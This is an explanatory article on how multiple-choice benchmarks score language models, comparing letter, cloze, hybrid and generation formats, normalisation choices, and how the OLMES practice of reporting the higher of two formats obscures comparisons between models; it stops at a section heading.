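# Reporting the Best Answer Format per Benchmark in Language Model Evaluation, and What It Hides

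## How a multiple-choice benchmark is turned into a score

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a few possible answers and a key that marks one of them correct. Researchers use such benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, largely because the grading is mechanical. A model's score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions on which its choice matches the key. Open questions are harder to grade because differently worded answers, such as "iron", "mostly iron" and "an alloy of iron and nickel", might all deserve credit. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best automatic judges of whether two phrases mean the same thing are themselves language models.

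To score a language model on a multiple-choice benchmark, evaluators must decide what text to give it and what to count as its choice. Several procedures, or formats, are in common use, and the same model can score tens of points higher in one than in another. Some evaluators now run two formats and report only the higher score. Readers need to know what each format measures to understand what that leaves out.

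### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer string follows by multiplication: the probability of its first token after the text, times that of its second token after the text and the first token, and so on. These products soon become tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead:

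ln P(answer|question) = ln p(token 1|question) + ln p(token 2|question, token 1) + …

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so a long answer tends to get a lower total than a short one, even when the long answer is better.

A base model has been trained only on this next-token prediction, so it might answer a question or continue with another one, as an exam paper would. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable replies, so it usually answers. Comparing probabilities avoids the problem because the evaluator looks only at how probable the model finds each candidate answer, and the model doesn't have to write anything. Biderman and colleagues recommend this method for base models and for small or weak ones for roughly this reason.

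Evaluators often put solved examples before the question. These demonstrations show the model what the task is and what an answer looks like, without changing the model. "5-shot" means five demonstrations and "0-shot" means none.

### One question in four formats

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, gives this example question: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

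In the letter format, the prompt contains the question, then the four options on separate lines with the labels A to D, then the word "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities of the four labels as the next token and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. If that is B, the label for iron, the model gets the point. The evaluator doesn't use the probability of the word "iron". Each label is a single token, so one pass through the model is enough. Most tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens) treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each label in the list to match the label in the answer. Researchers also call this format MCF (multiple-choice formulation), symbol-based, joint or "MMLU-style".

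In the cloze format, also called CF, completion or separate, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but no options. The evaluator appends "basalt" and computes its log-probability, does the same separately for "iron", "magma" and "quartz", and picks the option with the highest score, usually after one of the corrections described below. In the question about the Earth's core, "which of the following" now refers to a list that is not there, and an option such as "none of the above" becomes meaningless.

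The hybrid format combines the prompt of the letter format with the scoring of the cloze format. The prompt lists the options, but the evaluator compares the probabilities of "basalt", "iron" and so on, not of the letters. Answer length matters less here than in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues note that once the first token or two have singled out an option, the remaining tokens have probabilities near one, because the model can copy them from the list. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) omits the letters and lists the options in a running phrase, separated by commas. The hybrid format is less common than the other two, but according to Biderman and colleagues, the developers of GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon used it for their published MMLU scores. So did early versions of the Language Model Evaluation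 Harness, the widely used software that Biderman and colleagues maintain.

The remaining procedure is free generation. The evaluator shows the model the question, normally with its options, lets it write a reply, and then runs a program that searches the reply for an answer. A program that looks for "the answer is" followed by a letter will find B in "The core is mostly iron, so the answer is B", but nothing in "Iron, because iron is dense and sank to the centre". The model then loses the point for a correct reply unless the evaluator has written a second search pattern. Biderman and colleagues warn that readers without the extraction code or the model's outputs cannot tell wrong answers from right answers in the wrong form. The settings that control how randomly the model picks its words can also change the score.

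Many commercial services do not reveal their models' probabilities, so evaluators often have to score the text a model generates. The procedure also tends to depend on the type of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, has a cloze version for base models and a generation version for instruction-tuned ones. In the generation version, the model may write up to 2,048 tokens before a program matches its reply against the options.

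### Correcting the cloze score

Because raw log-probabilities favour short answers, evaluators who use the cloze format usually apply a normalisation, a correction for the length of an answer or for how common the phrase is. Gu and colleagues compare four scores:

- None: ln P(answer|question)
- Per token: ln P(answer|question) / number of tokens in the answer
- Per character: ln P(answer|question) / number of characters in the answer
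- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): ln(P(answer|question)/P(answer|"Answer:"))

Whichever score the evaluator uses, the option with the highest value is taken as the model's answer. PMI measures how much the question raises an answer's probability above its usual level, so a stock phrase gets no advantage from being likely after almost anything. It requires extra computation because the evaluator also needs the probability of each answer after the word "Answer:" alone.

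An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. The question is "What turns the flow of a river into electricity for a city?", and the table lists the log-probabilities a model gives to three options. Character counts include the space before the answer, and bold type marks the winner under each score.

| Answer | Tokens | Characters | None | Per token | Per character | After "Answer:" alone | PMI |
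|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sun | 2 | 8 | **−6.0** | −3.00 | −0.75 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| a wheel on the side of an old mill | 9 | 35 | −18.0 | **−2.00** | −0.51 | −22.0 | +4.0 |
| a hydroelectric dam | 4 | 20 | −9.0 | −2.25 | **−0.45** | −17.0 | **+8.0** |

Without a correction, the sun scores highest because it is short and common. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens puts the mill wheel first, because its many small, predictable words raise its average. Dividing by characters puts the dam first, because "hydroelectric" has thirteen letters but only two tokens. PMI also puts the dam first, because the question raises the dam's log-probability by 8 and lowers the sun's by 1. The model and its probabilities after the question are the same in all four cases.

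Real differences can be nearly as large. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Gu and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 8B, a base model with eight billion parameters, scored 37.0% with no correction, 47.6% per character, 50.0% per token and 56.2% with PMI. On HellaSwag, where the answers are whole sentences, the same model did best per character (81.8%) and worst with no correction (62.8%), and scored 71.1% with PMI. No single correction gives the highest score on every benchmark, so Gu and colleagues fix the choice for each one. They use PMI for ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the per-character score for MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, and no correction for WinoGrande.

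The two length corrections give more similar scores than the invented example might suggest. Averaged over the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested, the scores differ by at most 2.3 points on any benchmark. Some evaluators prefer to count characters or bytes because token counts depend on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues reply that the correction is only used to rank answers within one model, whose tokenizer stays the same, and this seems right. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters favors "yes" because it is one letter longer than "no", and a few models score slightly higher as a result.

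### What the benchmarks ask

Seven benchmarks come up often in work on formats. Each benchmark's chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which depends only on the number of options.

| Benchmark | What an item asks | Kind | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | A grade-school science question, from the harder part of the ARC collection | Question | 4, rarely 3 or 5 | about 25% |
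| MMLU | An exam question in one of 57 academic and professional subjects | Question | 4 | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | An elementary science question that calls for an outside fact and some reasoning | Question | 4 | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | A question about everyday objects and situations | Question | 5 | 20% |
| HellaSwag | Which ending most plausibly continues a short passage | Continuation | 4 | 25% |
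| PIQA | Which of two methods achieves a practical, physical goal | Continuation | 2 | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns belongs in the blank in a sentence | Continuation | 2 | 50% |

The division into questions and continuations comes from *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026). It classifies each benchmark as a whole, so it fits some items badly. One OpenBookQA item begins "When standing miles away from Mount Rushmore" and leaves the model to finish the sentence. PIQA mixes sentence beginnings with goals and plain questions.

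WinoGrande reverses the usual cloze format by putting each answer option in the prompt and scoring the text that follows it. One item says that John moved a couch from the garage to the backyard to make space, and then that "the ___ is small". The evaluator fills the blank with "garage", then with "backyard", and scores the words "is small" each time. The scored text is the same for both options, so correcting for length does not change which option scores higher.

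### The format gap

The format gap is a model's accuracy in the letter format minus its accuracy in the cloze format on the same benchmark. With five demonstrations, Gu and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge at 79.3% in the letter format and 57.1% in the cloze format, a gap of +22.2 points. Falcon-7B, an open model of about the same size, scored 27.2% in the letter format and 49.7% in the cloze format, a gap of −22.5 points. An evaluator who reports only each model's higher score would give 79.3% and 49.7%, which hides both gaps. The sign can also change between benchmarks for the same model, as Llama 3 8B has a gap of −18.0 points on HellaSwag.

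Falcon's 27.2% is barely above the chance level. In a similar test on ARC-Challenge, Biderman and colleagues put the 95% margin of error at between two and three points either way, so 27.2% is hard to distinguish from guessing. But Falcon's cloze score shows that the model has learned a fair amount of the science. GPT-NeoX-20B is a more extreme case, scoring 72.4% by cloze and 26.5% by letter on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the same collection.

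The gap between a model's letter and cloze scores on a benchmark depends partly on how each score is computed, which the terms "letter" and "cloze" don't fully specify. The most obvious choice is normalisation. Llama 3 8B scores 77.2% by letter on OpenBookQA, so going by the cloze scores above, its format gap there is 21.0 points with PMI, 27.2 per token, 29.6 per character and 40.2 with no correction. An evaluator could therefore get a larger or smaller gap from the same model by choosing a different normalisation.

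Demonstrations matter about as much. Lee and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, with and without them. On CommonsenseQA, the letter score's lead over the cloze score fell from 24.9 points with no demonstrations to 3.6 with five, mainly because the cloze score rose from 45.9% to 70.8%. On PIQA, the letter score rose, and its deficit shrank from 29.6 points to 1.5.

The template, the fixed wording around each question, also varies between papers. Gu and colleagues keep "Question:" and "Answer:" in most of their cloze prompts, while Lee and colleagues drop both and give the model only the question. Papers also average MMLU results differently. Biderman and colleagues count every question equally, as the benchmark's official script does, whereas Gu and colleagues average over the 57 subjects. That choice changes the scores in Gu and colleagues' comparison by at most 1.6 points.

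Published labels rarely include these details. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", while a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face gave the same model 60.2% under the same description. Gu and colleagues traced the difference to the answer format, which was letters for Meta and cloze for the leaderboard.

Adding the format to a score's label helps, but scores with the same label can still be computed differently. Gu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both tested Llama 3.2 1B in the cloze format with five demonstrations. On the same 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions, Gu and colleagues got 43.5% and Lee and colleagues got 37.3%. Gu and colleagues normalised with PMI and used a template with "Question:" and "Answer:" and five hand-picked demonstrations. Lee and colleagues normalised by the number of tokens, used the bare question, and averaged over five random draws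 of demonstrations. Normalisation alone could probably account for most of the difference, because Gu and colleagues found that TinyLlama-1.1B, a model of similar size, scored 38.1% with PMI and 32.2% per token with everything else held fixed. On HellaSwag, Gu and colleagues got 67.3% and Lee and colleagues got 63.4%. Some of that difference may be sampling error, because Gu and colleagues scored a random sample of 1,000 items while Lee and colleagues scored all 10,042.

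## Reporting the higher of two formats: where the rule came from and how it works

Evaluators have chosen scoring methods benchmark by benchmark for as long as they have tested large language models on multiple-choice questions. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, it got much better results by scoring each answer as a completion of the question. Gu and colleagues trace the cloze format to that evaluation. On most benchmarks, OpenAI divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, but on a few, including ARC and OpenBookQA, it used the PMI correction because that worked much better.

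HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests, later compared the letter and cloze formats under the names "joint" and "separate". Some models did much better with the letter format, but Gu and colleagues note that only one model in the original study, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, could take full advantage of it. For most models of that generation, cloze was a reasonable default.

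Newer models then learned to answer by letter, some sooner than others. Developers and leaderboards switched to the letter format at different times and on different benchmarks, usually keeping the old name for the score. The best-of-formats rule was a response to the resulting confusion.

### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In 2023, users noticed that the leaderboard's MMLU score for LLaMA-65B, then the top-ranked model, was far below the score in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the program written by MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard used the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and a third from HELM.

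All three programs give the model nearly the same prompt, with five demonstrations, the question and the four lettered options, but they score different things. The original program compares only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM's program takes the model's most probable next token from the whole vocabulary and gives a point only if that token is the right letter. If the top token is "Zygote", the model gets no point, even if the right letter is more probable than the other three. The Harness, as of January 2023, computed the probability of each letter followed by the full text of its answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", which is close to the hybrid format.

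| Model | Four letters compared (original) | Letter as top token (HELM) | Letter plus answer text (Harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranks first of the eight models under the Harness and third under the other two programs. The choice of program also moves the scores of strong and weak models in opposite directions. Scoring the answer's text instead of its letter lowers LLaMA-65B's score by almost 15 points but raises Falcon-7B's, which is at chance when letters are scored, by almost 10.

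Hugging Face considered picking the program with the highest average score across all the models, to "unlock" as many of their abilities as possible. It believed this was the original program, although HELM's program has a slightly higher average in Hugging Face's own figures (42.6% against 42.3%). It also worried that comparing only four letters narrows the possible answers and might help weak models too much. Volunteers rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Every model on the leaderboard would now get its MMLU score from the letter format, including models that could only guess in it.

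### Gemini Ultra's 90%

Later in 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.04% on MMLU and compared this with the score of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) points out that the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4's came from ordinary prompting with five demonstrations. Gemini Ultra's came from "chain-of-thought with uncertainty routing", in which the model writes out its reasoning several times and the majority answer counts if enough of the attempts agree. With ordinary five-demonstration prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, compared with GPT-4's reported 86.4%. Google's comparison therefore put Gemini Ultra 3.6 points ahead, but under the same method it would have been 2.7 points behind.

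The same problem arises here, although neither method is the cloze format. If a developer can choose the method that suits its own model, and readers see one number per model, the numbers partly reflect the choice of method.

Mai and Liang also tested 25 models on all of MMLU with one simple prompt, which they changed only where a model required it. Claude 3, for example, tended to reply in full sentences, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. All eight models available only through their developers' services scored below the developers' reported results, by between 1.4 points (Claude 3 Haiku) and 5.0 points (Claude 2.1). Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 16 came within two points of the reported score. The developers of the closed models may have tuned their prompts to their own models, or HELM's prompt may have suited those models badly, as Claude 3's full-sentence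 replies suggest. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, and many developers had not published enough of their prompts for anyone else to check.

### Published scores on ARC-Challenge

By 2024, leaderboards, papers and model cards listed several incompatible ARC-Challenge scores for the same model. Gu and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo open models, collected these scores. The table below shows some of them, with letter-format scores marked "L". The rest are cloze scores, though the Mistral paper doesn't fully document its method.

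| Model | Hugging Face leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Mistral 7B paper | OLMo paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 48.5 | 53.7 L | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | – | 67.6 L | 67.3 L |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | – | 55.5 | – | – | 78.6 L |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | – | – | 78.6 L | 79.3 L |
| Demonstrations | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

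The leaderboard and Meta's model card give Llama 3 8B different scores under the same "25-shot" label. The gap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B is 0.8 points on the leaderboard, small enough to call a tie, but 11.0 points on the model card. Llama 2 7B's scores are nearly the same in both sources because that model gained almost nothing from the letter format. Because the gain varies by model, cloze scores can't be converted into letter scores by adding a constant.

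On MMLU, by contrast, evaluators almost always used letters, and weaker models scored close to chance. In a table listing both benchmarks, a weak model could therefore appear to know a fair amount of science from its ARC-Challenge score but almost nothing about any subject from its MMLU score.

### How much of the difficulty came from hiding the options

ARC has an Easy part and a Challenge part, and for years language models did much worse on the Challenge part. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, argues that most of this gap came from the cloze format, which hides the answer options from the model. (A preprint, *In Case You Missed It*, appeared in December 2024, some months after OLMES.) In that format, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84% on Easy and 64% on Challenge. When it saw the options and answered by letter, it scored 98% and 93%. The gap fell from 20 points to 5,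 and for Mistral Large from 18 to 3.

Scores on other benchmarks rose as much. On OpenBookQA, Llama 3.1 70B went from 48% to 89%, and Qwen 2.5 72B went from 47% to 96%, above the human score of 92%. On Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, Llama 3.1 70B went from 52% to 76%. Researchers had cited the gap between models and people on Social IQA as evidence that models lack social common sense. Borchmann replies that the comparison was unfair because people had seen the answer options but the models had not. When answering by letter, the best models in the study still scored about 5 points below people, so the format explained only part of the gap.

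Borchmann's explanation is that some questions are "hardly answerable in separation". One ARC question asks which of several animals most likely has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, and wrong if they include a horse. A model given only the question and the word "puppy" cannot determine whether the answer is right. Borchmann used GPT-4o to classify the questions, and it labeled 31% of ARC-Challenge and 21% of ARC-Easy as unanswerable without the other options.

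These percentages are rough because they come from one model's judgement, and one of the worked examples in its instructions has a label that contradicts its explanation. The example, about molten rock meeting the surrounding rock, is labelled "unanswerable", but the stated reason is that "one can easily verify" each option.

Even if the 31% figure is taken at face value, these questions can't account for the whole gain. If Llama 3.1 70B had guessed on all of them in the cloze format and then answered every one correctly by letter, its score would have risen by about 23 points, but it rose by 29. Qwen 2.5 32B gained 35 points, from 59% to 94%, which is about 12 more than these questions could explain. Their real contribution is probably smaller than 23 points, because a model can often do better than guess on them in the cloze format. Separate accuracy figures for the two groups of questions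 would help measure it, but Borchmann gives only totals.

The rest of the gain must come from other differences between the formats. Moving from cloze to letters lets the model see the options, and the evaluator stops scoring the text of the answers. The size of the gain also depends on normalisation. Borchmann used the per-character correction, which is a poor choice for the cloze format on OpenBookQA. Llama 3 70B scored 48.6% with it, 59.4% with PMI and 88.4% by letter, so better normalisation would have closed about a quarter of the gap without showing the model the options.

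Developers rarely said which format they had used in their published reports, so Borchmann also tried to identify it by running each model in both formats and checking which result came close to the published one. On ARC-Challenge the two results usually differ by 15 points or more, so the match is seldom in doubt. By this test, three developers changed format between one model and the next without drawing attention to it.

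| Models compared | Gain in published scores | Gain if both by cloze | Gain if both by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3 70B | 57.4 → 92.9 (+35.5) | 57.4 → 64.2 (+6.8) | 79.6 → 91.3 (+11.7) |
| Mixtral 8x7B → Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 → 91.3 (+31.6) | 59.9 → 70.7 (+10.8) | 83.3 → 91.8 (+8.5) |
| DeepSeek 67B → DeepSeek V2 | 59.0 → 92.4 (+33.4) | 60.1 → 70.3 (+10.2) | 84.6 → 92.2 (+7.6) |

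(Borchmann's table labels the DeepSeek 67B score as a letter score, but the numbers fit cloze much better, so the label looks like a mistake.) In each pair, well over half of the published improvement came from the change of format. Meta also switched only some benchmarks. The published scores for Llama 3 70B match the letter format on ARC-Challenge but the cloze format on OpenBookQA and Social IQA, where letters would have added 40 and 22 points. If Meta had simply wanted the highest scores, it would have switched all three, so it seems more likely that it chose the formats out of habit.

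Borchmann recommends showing the options on nearly all multiple-choice benchmarks. The exceptions are tasks that amount to continuing a text, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and yes-or-no questions, where showing both options adds nothing. This is good advice for the models in the study, nearly all of which had at least six billion parameters and could already answer by letter. A rule for comparing models of every strength also has to cover models that cannot answer by letter.

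### The OLMES procedure

Gu and colleagues wrote OLMES for base models across that whole range, including half-trained ones. An evaluator who follows it does this for each of ten benchmarks:

1. Take the test questions if their answers are public, and the validation questions otherwise. If there are more than 1,500, use a fixed random sample of 1,000. (MMLU is an exception, with all 14,042 questions.)
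2. Put the same five hand-picked demonstrations before every question, with their right answers spread over the different letters.
3. Run the model on all the questions in the letter format and compute its accuracy.
4. Run it again in the cloze format, with the normalisation that OLMES prescribes for that benchmark, and compute its accuracy.
5. Report the higher of the two accuracies.

In the last step, the evaluator compares two totals. The evaluator doesn't mix formats within a benchmark, but the same model can get a letter score on ARC-Challenge and a cloze score on HellaSwag. Gu and colleagues put a dagger beside each letter score, so a reader can see which format scored higher. Their appendix gives both scores for the 15 models they used to develop the standard. For the other 25 models in their longest table, they print only the higher score.

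They give a different reason for each format. The letter format is closer to how people take such tests, and it gives higher and more representative scores for models that can use it. As models approach a perfect score, cloze results lag behind and stop separating good models from better ones. But a model that has not yet learned to answer by letter scores near chance in that format however much it knows, so only its cloze score is informative. Within a single training run, likewise, the cloze score is useful early and the letter score late. Taking the higher score is meant to give each model the format that works for it, so that small, large and partly trained models can be compared on one scale.

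That argument assumes that both scores measure knowledge of the subject, and that one of the formats sometimes fails to measure it properly. If so, the higher score is the better measure. The argument is most convincing when the letter score is at chance, because then something has clearly gone wrong. It is weaker when both formats work but give different scores.

Gu and colleagues also use the rule to answer a common objection to the letter format: some models favour a particular letter whatever the question, so their scores depend on how often that letter is right. They reply that the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, so a model that always chose B would score little better than chance. Its cloze score would then usually be higher, and since the order of the options has no effect in the cloze format, the reported score would be free of the bias. They also considered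 the more thorough remedy of running every question several times with the options rotated through the positions, but decided that the gain in robustness was too small to justify the extra computation.

The reply works for extreme bias but not for moderate bias. Suppose a model would score 70% by letter if it were unbiased, but scores 62% because it picks B too often, and scores 55% by cloze. An evaluator following OLMES reports 62%, the higher of the two measured scores, so the cloze run does not correct the 8 points lost to bias. Many models that can answer by letter presumably have moderate bias of this kind.

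Gu and colleagues tested how much small changes to the prompt affect the result. For five models and three benchmarks, they reworded the prompt slightly, swapped three of the five demonstrations, and then did both. The average score over the four versions was usually within one point of the original and never more than 1.4 points from it. For each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the same format won in all four versions. These results suggest the procedure is stable, but all the variants were natural prompts with carefully chosen demonstrations. Gu and colleagues expect larger differences with odd labels or randomly drawn examples.

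### Choosing the format but not the normalisation

OLMES allows the format to vary between models, but not the normalisation. An evaluator must use the prescribed correction even when another would give the model a higher score. On BoolQ, 7 of the 15 models score highest with the per-character correction, and one of them, OLMo-1B, would score 4.7 points higher with it. Gu and colleagues reject this gain because it arises from the fact that "yes" happens to have one more letter than "no". They describe their approach as better than "blindly optimizing for the best performance".

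Reporting the higher of two formats also optimises for the best performance, so treating format differently from normalisation needs a reason. Gu and colleagues don't give one, but their results suggest two. First, the choice of normalisation matters much less. Using the prescribed correction instead of each model's best one lowers the average score across the 15 models by at most 1.1 points on any benchmark, while requiring the same format for every model can lower a single model's score by more than 20. Second, the better format should differ between models because some have learned to answer by letter and others haven't. Nobody has explained why BoolQ answers should need a length correction for OLMo-1B but not for OLMo-7B.

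The second reason would justify a narrower rule than the one in OLMES. To excuse models that can't use letters, an evaluator could report the letter score when it is clearly above chance and the cloze score otherwise. OLMES has no such check and reports the higher score, however small the margin. For Pythia-1B, the weakest of the 15 models, that is the cloze score on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception is BoolQ, where the model scored 56.8% by letter and 56.6% by cloze. With 1,000 questions, that is a difference of two answers, which is hardly evidence that the model has learned the letter format for this benchmark alone.

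### Four levels of choice

Evaluators who agree that no single format suits everything can still base the choice on different things. The last column below shows how many format choices are needed to test 15 models on the ten OLMES benchmarks, which have 23,202 questions in total.

| The format depends on | Example | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | Hugging Face's leaderboard, Borchmann's recommendation | 10 |
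| The model and the benchmark | OLMES | 150 |
| The type of model | *Global PIQA* | 2 |
| The question | Systems that predict the better format from its wording | 23,202 |

When the format depends only on the benchmark, all models get the same test, so a difference between two scores can't come from a difference in format. But some models may get a test they can't take, as Falcon-7B did on MMLU.

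*Global PIQA* uses a cloze format for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones. It recommends the written version for most purposes, because the cloze version can be hard for base models without demonstrations. Because the formats differ, comparing a base model's score with that of its instruction-tuned successor mixes the effect of the tuning with the effect of the format, though two instruction-tuned models remain comparable.

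Under OLMES, the evaluator can choose the format only after computing both scores, which depend on the answer key, whereas a rule based on the benchmark or the type of model lets the evaluator choose before running anything. OLMES therefore gives every model two attempts at each benchmark. The format can also change between two versions of the same model, since a little more training may push the letter score past the cloze score.

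Choosing a format separately for each question is legitimate only if the choice relies on the question's wording and never on the answer key. An evaluator who kept the better result on every question would mark a model correct whenever either format gave the right answer. With four options, a model that guessed at random in each format would then score about 44% on average, instead of 25%.

### What Ai2 does now

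Ai2 has built the rule into its evaluation software. According to the software's instructions, the standard OLMES version of ARC-Challenge runs both formats, "reporting the max". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation of OLMo models, uses the OLMES suite to compare base models.

Ai2 changed its approach with the third generation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Gu, names one format for most of its multiple-choice benchmarks and uses it for every model in the table. Row titles such as "ARC MC", "PiQA MC" and "HellaSwag RC" show the format, with MC for letters and RC for cloze. ARC, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQA use letters. HellaSwag and WinoGrande use cloze, as Borchmann recommends, and most models in the OLMES tests also did better with cloze on those two. The choice still draws on experience of which format works, but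 it is now made by benchmark rather than by model.

Ettinger and colleagues also turned five tests with written answers into multiple-choice versions and reported both sets of results. In the table for the 7-billion-parameter model and its rivals, scores on a set of Jeopardy questions range from 83.2 to 92.8 when the models choose a letter and from 55.5 to 75.1 when they write the answer. Under a best-of-formats rule, only the multiple-choice scores would have been reported, and readers would not have seen how much the options help.

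Giving up the cloze fallback leaves the problem of weak models, which Ai2 needs to test because it tries out training data on small models before committing to a large one. For those with less than about a billion parameters, Ettinger and colleagues stop using accuracy and measure bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(right answer|question) / number of bytes in the right answer

A lower value is better. The wrong options don't affect the measure, so it can improve steadily while the model is still too weak to pick the right option more often than chance. It serves the same purpose as cloze accuracy did in OLMES early in training, but it uses a separate scale, so readers can't mistake a small model's result for a large model's accuracy. In tests on 25 small models trained for such studies, it gave a usable signal at sizes where the ordinary benchmarks gave none.

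They also changed other parts of OLMES. They replaced the samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could, to reduce noise. They dropped BoolQ because they found that models tend to switch between favouring the more common answer and favouring the less common one. A better normalisation or a second format would not have made scores on such a benchmark very informative.

Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), an evaluation program announced in June, builds on OLMES and is intended for repeated testing during model development. In the announcement's examples, the task name includes the answer format. For instance, "arc_challenge:mc:3shot" means ARC-Challenge, answered by letter, with three demonstrations. The announcement contains no rule for combining formats, so an evaluator could presumably still run a benchmark in two formats and keep the higher score, but the score's label would then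 have to include the format that produced it.

The program also compares two versions of a model question by question, with everything else held fixed, and reports the smallest difference that an evaluator could reliably tell from noise. Ai2 wants developers to use this to see whether a small change in the average is real. A best-of-formats score is unsuitable here because if one version answered by letter and the other by cloze, the changed answers would mostly reflect the format.

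Evaluators usually score what the strongest commercial models write, so they rarely have to choose between letters and cloze for these models. They still have to choose other settings, such as how much reasoning to allow. *Global PIQA* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 with step-by-step reasoning switched on. It allowed the Claude and Gemini models 1,024 tokens of reasoning and set GPT-5.4 to "medium", because the services offer different controls. Whether those settings are equivalent is a matter of judgement, much as it is with formats, but they were chosen in advance and published next to the scores.

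## What taking the higher score does to comparisons between models

Most readers use benchmark scores to compare models, so the difference between two scores matters more to them than either score alone. Under the best-of-formats rule, one model's score may come from the letter format and the other's from the cloze format. The difference then depends on both how far apart the models are within one format and how much one model's score changes between formats. A reader who sees only the higher scores can't separate the two.

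### One lead with two explanations

In the tests of 15 models by Gu and colleagues, two of Meta's Llama 2 models scored as follows on ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Letter | Cloze | Format gap | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | +11.1 | 67.3 (letter) |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | −1.6 | 54.2 (cloze) |
| Difference | 14.7 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

The larger model leads by 13.1 points in the reported scores, by 2.0 points if both models answer by cloze, and by 14.7 points if both answer by letter.

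A little algebra connects the three numbers. Write L for a model's letter score, C for its cloze score and G for its format gap, L − C. Suppose model A does better by letter and model B by cloze, so the reported difference is L(A) − C(B). Adding and subtracting C(A) gives the first line below, and adding and subtracting L(B) gives the second:

L(A) − C(B) = [C(A) − C(B)] + G(A)

L(A) − C(B) = [L(A) − L(B)] + G(B)

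For the Llama models, the first line is 13.1 = 2.0 + 11.1 and the second is 13.1 = 14.7 − 1.6. Both are exact, but they suggest different explanations. The first suggests that the 13B model knows only slightly more science than the 7B model and owes most of its lead to being good at answering with letters. The second suggests that the 13B model is far better at these questions, and that the rule slightly reduces its lead by letting the 7B model use cloze. A reader needs all four scores to see how much the choice of explanation matters, but the scores alone can't settle which is right, because that depends on what each format measures.

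Each model gets its better score, so G(A) is zero or positive and G(B) is zero or negative. The reported difference is therefore at least the cloze difference and at most the letter difference. The distance between those limits is G(A) − G(B), the model-by-format interaction, which is 12.7 points here. For a reader who thinks cloze is the right format, the rule overstates the 13B model's lead by 11.1 points, and for one who thinks letters are, it understates the lead by 1.6 points.

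Taking each model's higher score often means comparing models across formats. On ARC-Challenge, six of the 15 models score higher by letter and nine by cloze, so 54 of the 105 possible pairs compare a letter score with a cloze score. Lee and colleagues complain that using the best format for each benchmark "only reports the phenomenon without explaining it". An evaluator who publishes only the higher score doesn't fully report it either.

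Readers have only the higher score for the other 25 OLMES models. Two of the smallest are Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which has about twice as many parameters. Both have cloze scores on five of the ten benchmarks, and Llama leads on all five, by 3.4 to 18.4 points. On the other five, Qwen has a letter score and Llama a cloze score, and Qwen leads on four: ARC-Challenge by 4.9 points, MMLU by 7.1, OpenBookQA by 9.6 and Social IQA by 2.7.

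Qwen may know more of what those four benchmarks test, it may have learned to answer by letter at a smaller model size, or both. Its cloze scores would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the order changes

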